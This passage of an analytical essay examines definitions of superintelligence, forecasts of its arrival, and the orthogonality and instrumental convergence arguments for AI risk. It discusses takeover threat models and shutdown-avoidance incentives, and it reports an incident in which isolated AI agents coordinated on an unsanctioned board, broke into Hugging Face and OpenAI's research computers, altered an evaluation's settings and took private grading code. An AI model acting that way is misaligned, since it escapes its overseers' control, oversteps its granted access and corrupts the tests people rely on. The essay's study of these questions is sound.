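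Individual workers report much larger gains than the company as a whole achieved. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that in informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In METR's own earlier survey of AI users (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

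Counting lines of code raises the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this increase still implies that researchers' output more than doubled, if the code is as good as it used to be. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

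A doubled rate is evidence for Good's feedback loop, but it doesn't settle whether *r* is above 1. A single large improvement in coding tools could have raised the rate once and left it there. From the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped at Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace, but thezvi argues that the unreleased models' scores rule this out. The next measurement should be more informative. A rise from twice the old rate to four times would look like the runaway column, while a rise to only 2.2 times would not. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident of this.

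### Choosing experiments

If waiting for experiments is the main limit on the pace of research, a researcher who needs fewer of them could make much faster progress. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI models can choose experiments well. It used eight new research tasks, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. In each run, a human or AI researcher decided what to try and how to interpret the results. One fixed AI model did all the coding in every run. Each researcher could use one H100, a standard AI chip, for 40 hours within a total of 120 hours.

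Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored a "compute multiplier" of 2.3, which means it would typically need about 17 hours of chip time to match a result that took the best expert 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be small. The model cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts.

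The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of their final results, compared with the experts', has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Models have therefore become much quicker at finding good solutions, but their best solutions have not been improving any faster than before. Good's argument does not distinguish between designing more efficiently and producing a much better design.

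The tasks were deliberately easy to check and gave quick feedback, which favours machines. They also came with the research problem already chosen, and choosing problems seems to be harder for AI. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with the papers that human researchers went on to publish, and reports that the AI proposals fell well short. The models were better at finding the directions a field would take than at turning them into concrete approaches. Human experts don't fully agree about such choices. In TASTE, an Anthropic benchmark with 92 pairs of safety research proposals, human researchers agree with the benchmark's preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. Both tests reward agreement with people, so a machine with better judgement than any human might score badly on them, though there is little sign yet that current models have such judgement.

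### Four paths and their obstacles

Recursive improvement is one of four paths from AGI to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe. The paths can run in parallel, and progress on one can help the others.

| Path | How it would work | What could hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Bigger models, more data and more computing power | Good training text runs out; money, chips and energy can't keep up |
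| New methods | Changes to today's training methods, or replacements for them | Breakthroughs are unpredictable; today's methods may have flaws that patching can't fix |
| Groups of AIs | Many AGIs divide up work, as in a company or a market | Near-identical copies may add little; mistakes can spread through the group |
| Recursive improvement | AI produces better code, data and teamwork for later AI | Research gets harder; experiments take time; nobody can score general ability above the human level quickly and reliably |

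Scaling is the only path with enough history to extrapolate. Each year, computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. The product is 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold annual growth in "effective compute". At that rate, effective compute would grow ten-billionfold in ten years. Ability would grow by the same factor if it rises in proportion to effective compute, but by only ten equal steps if each tenfold increase adds one step. The trend can't show which is closer to the truth, and it may not last ten years.

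Most of the obstacles have possible remedies. A model that trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered output can get worse, so machine-written text cannot simply replace human text. But a model can also spend extra time searching for better answers and then train on the best of them, much as AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Where nobody can tell which answers are best, this process may stall or start to reward the wrong things. Genewein and colleagues consider this one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement.

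Their other obstacles include the abstraction barrier, which might keep individual AIs near the human level, and a deliberate slowdown. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, according to The Indian Express. Competition between companies and between countries makes a slowdown less likely. Forecasts of superintelligence therefore depend partly on what people will decide.

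Two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether "recursive self-improvement" has begun, because the phrase is used in different senses. The Indian Express uses it for an AI that designs its successor with no human help, and METR's findings don't show that this has happened. Genewein and colleagues also count weaker loops, in which AI helps people improve AI, and these already exist.

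### How the wording moves the date

Surveys of experts show how much a forecast can depend on a definition. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues reported a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

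An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The second milestone should therefore come no later than the first, but the forecasts put it 69 years later. Both questions were about what machines could do, not whether employers would use them, so slow adoption doesn't explain the gap. Perhaps respondents thought of surgeons and plumbers when asked about "every occupation", and of something more like a list of benchmarks when asked about "every task". Anyone who quotes only one of these dates as "what AI researchers expect" leaves out this disagreement.

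An older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), asked four groups of experts separately about human-level AI and superintelligence. It ran in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of 549 experts replied. The survey defined human-level AI as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave this a 50% chance by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

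Müller and Bostrom then told respondents to assume that such a machine exists and asked how soon another would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty. The thirty-year median was 90% among people who had attended conferences on AGI and 50% among the most-cited AI researchers.

The 75% assumes that human-level AI has already arrived, so the overall probability of superintelligence also depends on the chance of that happening. With a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, the probability of reaching superintelligence this way by 2070 is 0.5 × 0.75, or about 38%. Human-level AI that arrived after 2040 could add to the total. The estimate is rough because the two medians may come from different people.

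The question about superintelligence was also less demanding than the definition in the paper's introduction. That definition, which Bostrom gave in 2014, covers "virtually all domains of interest", whereas a machine could meet the question's criterion by surpassing everyone in most professions, even if it failed completely in the rest. Similarly, Müller and Bostrom report an average 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome under the heading of superintelligence, but respondents had to assume only human-level AI.

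These surveys are now mainly of historical interest. In an earlier poll from 2009, which Müller and Bostrom summarise, participants at a conference on AGI gave a machine an even chance of passing a Turing test by 2040. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025.

Newer forecasts give earlier dates, but for different milestones. In the AI Futures Model, a mathematical model of AI progress, a system is superintelligent if, at virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional. If a typical professional scored 50 and the best human 80, the system would need 140. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into this model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The probability that better research judgement alone would make each doubling of ability faster than the last rose from 51% to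 88%. They call the substitution naive because it assumes that the recent trend continues and that eight small tasks represent research at the leading companies. The flat trend in final results gives less reason to bring the date forward.

In November 2026, Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures and found that the company's research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of 2027.

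| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | A machine as good as a typical human at most professions | 2040 (50% chance) |
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | Machines better and cheaper than workers at every task | 2047 (50% chance) |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | Machines better and cheaper than workers in every occupation | 2116 (50% chance) |
| AI Futures Model | Twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | Mid-2030 (median) |
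| The same model with Jaffe and Sherburn's trend | As above | Late 2028 (median) |
| Todd | Near-full automation of one company's AI research | End of 2027 (plausible) |

Todd's date is the earliest partly because his milestone is the narrowest. A machine that ran all of Anthropic's research might still negotiate poorly or be unable to count coffee mugs. A system that met the AI Futures Model's definition in 2028 could still lose to thirty thousand coordinated experts, and so not meet Genewein and colleagues' definition. None of the dates applies to System D, which can disable a state's defences without being broadly intelligent and could be built before all of them or never.

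## Whether danger is part of the definition or has to be argued for

A forecast of superintelligence by 2028 is not a forecast of disaster by 2028. Bostrom's 2014 definition compares a machine's abilities with ours and does not mention what the machine wants, or whether it wants anything. It also leaves open whether the machine runs a power grid or sits in a sealed room answering questions. Anyone who uses this definition and expects a catastrophe needs further premises, and three do most of the work:

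1. Intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal.
2. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to gain resources and avoid being shut down.
3. A machine much more able than people could gain enough power to override them.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued for the first two, which he named the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis. The argument also rests on the assumptions that the machine has goals and acts on them, and that its developers fail to give it goals people could accept.

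Disagreement about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin, seems to lie mostly in premises of this kind. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down guests' arguments on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly over causes and forecasts. But across all topics, the speakers left about 40% of their definitions unstated, compared with 5% of their forecasts, so differences over meaning are easier to miss.

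### Clever machines with bad goals

A programmer can make a chess program play to lose instead of to win by reversing the sign of its scores. The program still looks just as many moves ahead. The orthogonality thesis holds that the same is true of minds in general: how intelligent they are doesn't determine what goals they have. It is meant to counter the hope that a machine intelligent enough to run the world would also be wise enough to run it well. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips.

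The obvious weakness of the orthogonality thesis is that it concerns which AIs could exist, not which are likely to. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the EA Forum, fairly criticizes people who defend the thesis as a claim about possibility and then use it as if it showed that hostile AI is likely. Showing that requires an argument about the goals that training will actually produce.

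Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make that argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that they compare training with evolution. Because evolution favoured people who found energy-rich food, people developed a taste for sugar. Once they could make what they liked, they invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. Similarly, developers who reward a model for winning people's approval may end up with a machine that drugs people to make them look happy.

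Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that training can go wrong in this way. One program that earned rewards for having few visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad argues that these were very simple systems, and that a language model understands why keys matter. Thorstad also told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

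The refusal shows that the model can identify what people want. It's weak evidence about what a more capable model would do, because a machine that planned to infect everyone would have good reason to give the same answer. Thorstad has a stronger point in asking how bad the goals would have to be. A machine whose goals put slightly too much weight on whether people drink green tea would have the wrong goals but would not threaten anyone. The risk argument requires goals that put so little weight on human control, or so much on some other outcome, that the machine would accept the loss of human control to get that outcome.

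*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the orthogonality thesis. It argues that intelligence always comes with values because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish. That may be true, but even if every intelligent machine must have values that reflect how it came about, those values need not be good for us, just as a cat's values are not good for mice.

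### Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the orthogonality thesis is true but argue that it can't support the conclusion people draw from it. In their reconstruction, the standard argument runs roughly like this:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. A machine with any level of intelligence can have any goal.
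3. So superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon say that the first premise concerns general intelligence, meaning a mind like ours but better, and that the second concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. If they are right, the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses and its conclusion doesn't follow.

They try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. Suppose both premises concern general intelligence. People can step back from their goals, ask whether they are worth having and change them, so a mind that greatly exceeds ours should be able to do this too. A superintelligence that set out to make paperclips might then give up that goal, and the second premise starts to look false.

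Now suppose both premises concern instrumental intelligence. Chess programs already have superhuman instrumental intelligence in their own domain, but they threaten nobody because they deal only with the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to realise that it needs electricity and that its opponents can be bribed or killed. Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of program to a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who must keep working out what the problem is. A program that can consider things so far beyond the board should also be able to ask whether winning at chess matters.

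Müller and Cannon give the example of an imaginary Go program called AlphaGo+++. People who worry about AI readily suppose that it could think "I cannot win if I am turned off", or even "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances", but never seem to suppose that it could think "some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to allow the program only some of these thoughts.

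Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program can consider all of these claims, but that being intelligent also means rejecting false ones. A more intelligent machine is less likely to conclude, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. If the program judges everything by how many games of Go it wins, then the claim that some things matter more than winning is false by its own standard. It may understand that killing people causes suffering and still not care. On this view, both premises can define intelligence as skill at reaching goals, so no term changes meaning between them.

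Häggström adds that such a machine would usually protect its goal. If someone asks a paperclip maximiser to preserve ecosystems instead, it will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, and that will nearly always be its current one. In unusual cases, switching would produce more paperclips, so the maximiser would switch. For example, a more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the new goal, and offer to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does.

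*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses cases like this one to distinguish two versions of the thesis. Its counterexamples refute the strong version, which holds that almost any goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. They do not refute the weak version, which requires only that some environment allows each combination.

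Häggström concedes that the reply would fail if three disputed claims in moral philosophy were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that discovers them must act on them. He doubts that all three are true but does not rule it out. Even if they are, people would be safe only if the true morality favours our survival. If the right thing to do were to maximise pleasure, a machine that did it might turn all available matter, including our bodies, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

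The charge of equivocation doesn't succeed, I think most readers of the exchange would agree, because the conclusion is only about a risk.

Reflection would block the argument for danger only if it led nearly every superintelligence to goals that spare us. People sometimes revise their goals, but that shows only that intelligent beings can do so, and people who reflect hard about ethics still reach very different conclusions.

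Häggström's reply also has a weak point, which is that it assumes a machine with one final goal and perfect insight into that goal. A trained model may have a muddle of goals, as people do, and could revise them on reflection in a direction nobody can predict. Müller and Cannon also accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly. System D is one such AI, since it can disable a state's defences without being broadly intelligent, and the debate about reflection hardly affects it.

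### What almost any goal rewards

The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive. Money, computing power and information would also help with almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that intelligent agents with very different final goals are therefore likely to pursue the same few things.

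Thorstad shows that the thesis combines claims of very different strength. Power would plausibly help with most goals. It is less obvious that most intelligent agents will pursue it, because agents usually care about several things at once. Thorstad, for example, would benefit from more money but would not rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught. The risk argument needs the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

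In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the thesis mathematically. For example, suppose a patient agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two places where it could settle. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 are assigned to shutdown and the two places in every possible order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six orders, so the agent stays on in the other four. If the room had 99 places, the agent would stay on in 99% of the orders. Turner and colleagues proved a general result of this kind, that for most ways of shuffling the rewards, keeping more options open is at least as good as keeping fewer.

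Thorstad replies by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has 9,900 states and the room still has 99, the same counting implies that about 99% of agents will choose Dreamland. If we believe this, the danger is easy to remedy. If instead a clever agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to how it would treat shutdown. A real agent also has one particular set of goals, which came from its training rather than from a random shuffle.

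The philosopher Dmitri Gallow similarly objects that randomly chosen desires produce only a bias towards certain choices. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid relying on random desires. It treats the chance that a human will override the machine as a hindrance to whatever the machine is trying to do, so the incentive to avoid being overridden doesn't depend on the goal. But it concedes that a prediction requires knowing an incentive's size as well as its direction.

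In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis. In Tarsney's model, an agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries over outcomes. An agent that maximises its expected satisfaction can't do worse by taking a position that offers every lottery another position does, plus some extra ones. The argument applies to survival, at least in idealised cases, because a machine that stays on can usually still do nothing, and to free information, because an agent can always ignore it.

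Real choices usually open some options and close others, and then power may have no fixed ranking. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, and the other three are equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, and the others have a probability of one sixth each. Two kinds of agent would rate these positions as follows, with 1 for complete satisfaction:

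| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hates one outcome and is happy with any other | 1 | 5/6 |
| Wants one outcome and dislikes all the others | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please prefers the first position and the one that is hard to please prefers the second, so someone who doesn't know an agent's goals can't predict which position it will seek. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power avoids this problem.

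The exception is absolute power, the ability to make any outcome certain. It would give both agents in the table a score of 1, the highest possible for agents of this type. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts little about machines in a world of many competing powers, where a bid for control is risky and closes off other options. It predicts much more about a machine with a good chance of taking over completely, unless the machine would lose too much by trying or expects to do well anyway. The second premise therefore depends heavily on the third.

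### Definitions that add agency

Both of Bostrom's theses concern agents, systems that act to achieve goals, but his definition of superintelligence doesn't require it to be an agent. His *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists agency separately, describing artificial intellects as "potentially autonomous agents".

Yudkowsky and Soares include agency in their definition of superintelligence. They describe intelligence as the work of predicting and steering the world. In their book, a superintelligence is a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering problem where there is room to do much better than humans.

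*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the book's website, explains the difference. Predictions have an objective standard because we can check them against what happens, but the scoring rule needs some care. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has an 80% chance. If the score is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, an honest forecast scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68, on average, while falsely claiming to be certain of rain scores 0.8. If the score is the logarithm of that probability, an honest forecast has the highest average score, and falsely claiming certainty risks an infinite penalty. Under a good rule, two excellent predictors with the same information will tend to agree.

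Steering has no such standard, because it depends on the goal. Two equally skilled generals can fight on opposite sides. A more capable machine should therefore predict more accurately, but its goals need not be any closer to what people want. This restates the orthogonality thesis.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, objects that their definition "builds their conclusion into their premise" by counting steering as part of intelligence. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without clearing it. The review is right that the definition makes every superintelligence an agent that shapes the world. But the definition doesn't specify the outcome, so a machine that steered the world towards exactly what people want would also qualify. Yudkowsky and Soares still have to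 argue that the outcome would be bad, and most of their book does so.

System C, the expert answerer that never acts and has no goals, meets Bostrom's 2014 definition but not the Yudkowsky-Soares definition, unless giving good answers about how to steer counts as steering. The claim that a superintelligence would pursue its own ends therefore almost follows from the Yudkowsky-Soares definition, while System C is a counterexample to it under Bostrom's.

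Yudkowsky and Soares answer that System C may not be possible. They argue that a machine can't predict the physical world very well unless it develops theories, designs experiments and changes its plans when it finds, for instance, that it needs stronger magnets. Even choosing what to think about next, they say, is a sort of steering. Reason's review replies that this shows only that a system without agency can't make certain predictions. A weather model that could run experiments would be more accurate than one that couldn't, but it still wouldn't control the weather.

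Both sides have a point, because "steering" can mean directing a search or trying to influence the world. A program that looks for a proof steers its search by dropping bad lines of reasoning and following good ones. It doesn't follow that the program has goals for what happens in the world after it finds the proof. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, steers its pieces toward a win but does nothing to stop anyone from closing the window it runs in. Experiments are a harder case because they require actions in the world, such as ordering the magnets. People could take those actions on the machine's advice, though it would be slower.

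*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by a group led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, proposes a way to build something like System C. Its "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions without acting in it. Today's language models learn by imitating what people write, and people sometimes lie to get what they want. The Scientist AI would instead learn to explain why people say what they say, treating a statement as evidence about the speaker rather than as something to copy.

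The proposal also uses this system as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and a separate rule would block the action if that probability were above a set limit, such as one in a million. The guardrail depends on the accuracy of these estimates, which are hardest to check for rare events. Nobody has demonstrated that such a system would stay free of goals at superhuman levels of ability, but the proposal shows that agency is a design choice, so it cannot be assumed without argument.

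Having no goals wouldn't make System C harmless either. A person with bad intentions could ask it how to bring down a power grid and then follow the instructions. That danger doesn't depend on either of Bostrom's theses, and the remedy is to control who can use the system and what they can ask it.

The argument that AI is dangerous doesn't require AI systems to "grow their own goals" independently of people, a fear that an essay in Persuasion dismisses. In Russell's example, a person gives the robot its goal of fetching coffee. The risk is that a machine could pursue an assigned goal, or one that training produced by accident, by means its owner would never have accepted.

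### From ability to power

The third premise holds that a machine far more able than people could overpower them. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, set out the version that concerns rival states:

1. AI takes over AI research, so that a small lead grows until nobody can catch up.
2. The leader's AI designs new weapons and defences, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's nuclear forces or missile defences that make them useless.
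3. The leader can then disarm every rival at little cost to itself.

They call the result a decisive strategic advantage. In the "dominance doctrine" a government or company holds it, while in the "extinction doctrine" people lose control of the AI and the AI holds it. Supporters of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without giving anyone the means to defeat everyone else. All three groups could use the same capability definition of superintelligence and still disagree about who, if anyone, would gain a decisive advantage.

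In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares support the premise with a comparison to chess. They point out that nobody can predict Stockfish's moves without being as good as Stockfish, but anyone can predict losing to it. They expect the same of a machine that steers the real world.

In chess, though, both sides start with equal forces. If Stockfish had only a king and a pawn against a full set of pieces, a careful beginner would win. A new AI system starts without an army or a power station, and it runs on computers that belong to someone else. The chess comparison doesn't show how much extra intelligence it would take to make up for that. According to Lawfare, one question the book leaves unsettled is whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

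A machine has some ways to gain a foothold. According to AI Frontiers, an AI with an account on the social network X asked its audience for money to hire a server and now holds more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. A machine with money can pay people to do what it can't do itself. But people gave this AI its account and the donations, and it would need to do far more than that against opponents trying to stop it.

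Those opponents would have AI too. In the podcast debates that Koçak and colleagues studied, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so nobody keeps a decisive lead, and that each person's AI assistant would block attacks by other AIs the way a spam filter blocks spam. This objection is good if rival systems stay close in ability and their owners can trust them, but much weaker if recursive improvement gives one system a long lead or if the defending systems have the same faults as the attackers.

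In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most direct case for separating ability from power, by which they mean the capacity to change one's environment. They point out that knowledge, tools and institutions have made people far more powerful than they were thousands of years ago, though our brains have hardly changed. They infer that what an AI can do in the world depends largely on what people connect it to, and that ordinary measures such as monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs can limit its power.

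Narayanan and Kapoor also made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They reasoned that much of the error in such forecasts comes from the unpredictability of the events themselves. If good human forecasters are already close to the limit of what can be predicted, a superhuman machine has little room to do better.

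The forecasting site Metaculus has since run contests between people and machines. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both, according to the news agency AFP. No AI had won it before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a separate comparison between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, on questions from May to August. The professionals' team led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in spring 2026, but it was 20 points in spring 2025.

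These Metaculus scores are logarithmic, so we can convert them back into probabilities. A lead of 20 points means that where the bots gave 50% to what happened, the professionals typically gave about 61%. With a lead of 0.26 points, the professionals would typically have given 50.1%.

The prediction has narrowly survived so far, because a tie is not a clear win for AI. The team comparison is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind than the Cup, which anyone can enter and whose questions are not all about geopolitics. Two rounds in a row with almost no gap could mean either that both teams have reached a limit or that the bots are overtaking the people. If the bots lead clearly in 2027, the idea that people are already near the limit will be hard to defend.

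Even that would do little to change the argument about power. Knowing who will win an election doesn't enable someone to change the result, though they could make a lot of money from it. A system that forecasts poorly can still do harm. System D can shut down a country's defences without being able to predict who will win its next election.

The harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that people give machines power because doing so is useful. An assistant that can read a company's email, spend its money and change its software is more useful than one that can only give advice. A capable machine may also get around the restrictions people keep. So ability isn't the same as power, but it gives people a reason to hand power over and helps a machine get more. How much power the machine gets depends on how good the restrictions are, which a definition of superintelligence can't settle.

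### Superintelligence that is safe by name

Companies have attached more comforting properties to the word. In his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg described superintelligence that everyone would have and that would help them pursue their own goals. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, wrote *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. It describes very advanced AI that always serves people, stays within limits and tends to concentrate on particular fields.

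Both are reasonable descriptions of what one might want to build, but they assume that developers can make a machine of that ability do what people want, which the risk arguments dispute. Zuckerberg does acknowledge in his letter that superintelligence will raise new safety concerns. Suleyman asks in his essay how people could control something designed to keep getting smarter than they are, and admits that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer.

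Under Microsoft's version, a system also needs less ability to count as superintelligence. One of Microsoft's main examples is medical superintelligence, which would diagnose illness better than doctors. A system that did only this would, like System A, fail all the capability definitions. Microsoft could build it, show that it is safe and truthfully say it had built a safe humanist superintelligence. That would not show that superintelligence in Bostrom's sense can be safe, because he uses the word to mean something else.

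Good left safety out of his 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine. He wrote that the first such machine would be our last necessary invention, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Because docility is a separate condition, readers can still ask whether the machine would meet it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Some of this has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while the company was testing their cybersecurity skills. An independent investigation that METR published in August found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. In the same month,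 according to an OpenAI account quoted in thezvi's newsletter, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change an evaluation's settings and retrieve private grading code.

These agents were not superintelligent under any of the capability definitions. They were closer to System B, with its uneven abilities. A machine evidently doesn't have to outdo tens of thousands of experts to act harmfully, so a rule that applied only to machines that capable would not have covered this case.

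The break-in also looks like a real example of pursuing an instrumental goal, because knowing how a test is scored helps with almost any aim an agent might have in it. It counts against the claim in Reason's review that language models have no ability to act in the world. It also shows why Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence, because a model that can explain why breaking into another company's computers is wrong may still do it during a task.

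It is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills, so we can't infer from the share that joined in, about 58%, how often agents would do this in ordinary work. They were also in contact with one another, so the decisions of the 700 participants were not independent. Most importantly, an agent that wants to know how someone will grade its work is very different from one that would disempower humanity to get what it wants. METR's account of their motives fits Thorstad's claim that agents may pursue some power without pursuing it to that extreme.

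The incident also doesn't show how a contest with a prepared opponent would end. Hugging Face is a company that shares software, and breaking into it is very different from defeating a state that can cut cables, switch off data centres and send soldiers. These agents mostly seem to have stopped at the scoring of a test, but they had no realistic chance of taking over, so nobody can tell from them whether more capable agents would stop there too.

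## Keeping one meaning through the whole risk argument

A broad definition of superintelligence makes it more likely, but makes any given example of it less dangerous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not meet any capability definition of superintelligence. If we loosened a definition until they did, superintelligence would already exist, and we would know that it can exist without destroying the world. If we instead used a threat definition, reserving the word for a machine able to overpower a state, superintelligence would be much less likely to arrive soon and much more frightening if it did.

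This trade-off makes it easy to get the risk wrong by taking one number from each definition. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 1,000 equally likely futures. In 900, somebody builds a machine that meets a broad definition, such as beating all humans at most cognitive tasks. In 150, somebody builds a machine that can overpower a state. Such a machine might never use that power, but in 90 of those 150 futures it causes a catastrophe. Those 90 futures are 10% of the 900 and 60% of the 150.

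| Definition | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of catastrophe if they do | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad throughout | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Threat throughout | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Broad, then threat | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Threat, then broad | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.015 |

Someone who multiplies the 90% by the 60% gets a risk of 54%, which is six times too high, because the 60% holds only in the 150 futures with a machine that can overpower a state, not in all 900. The opposite mistake gives 1.5%, which is six times too low.

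A social media post by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, could lead a careless reader into the 54% mistake. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Wang wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that AI could soon vastly outperform the best humans in nearly every field. He also warned that people might lose control of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". A machine could meet the first description without coming close to the second. Wang expects AI to improve itself, so his warning depends on whether self-improvement would take AI from the first to the second.

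### Catastrophes that fit only one definition

The two consistent calculations give the same result because they include the same 90 catastrophes. This assumes that each catastrophe involves a system that meets both definitions.

System D violates the assumption because it can disable a state's defences without being broadly intelligent. Suppose that systems like D cause catastrophes in 30 other futures. The threat definition then covers 120 catastrophes and the broad one still covers 90, so anyone using the broad definition has to add the missing 3% separately. System C can also violate the assumption if a terrorist causes a catastrophe by following its advice. C is broadly superintelligent, but it may not meet a threat definition because it never acts.

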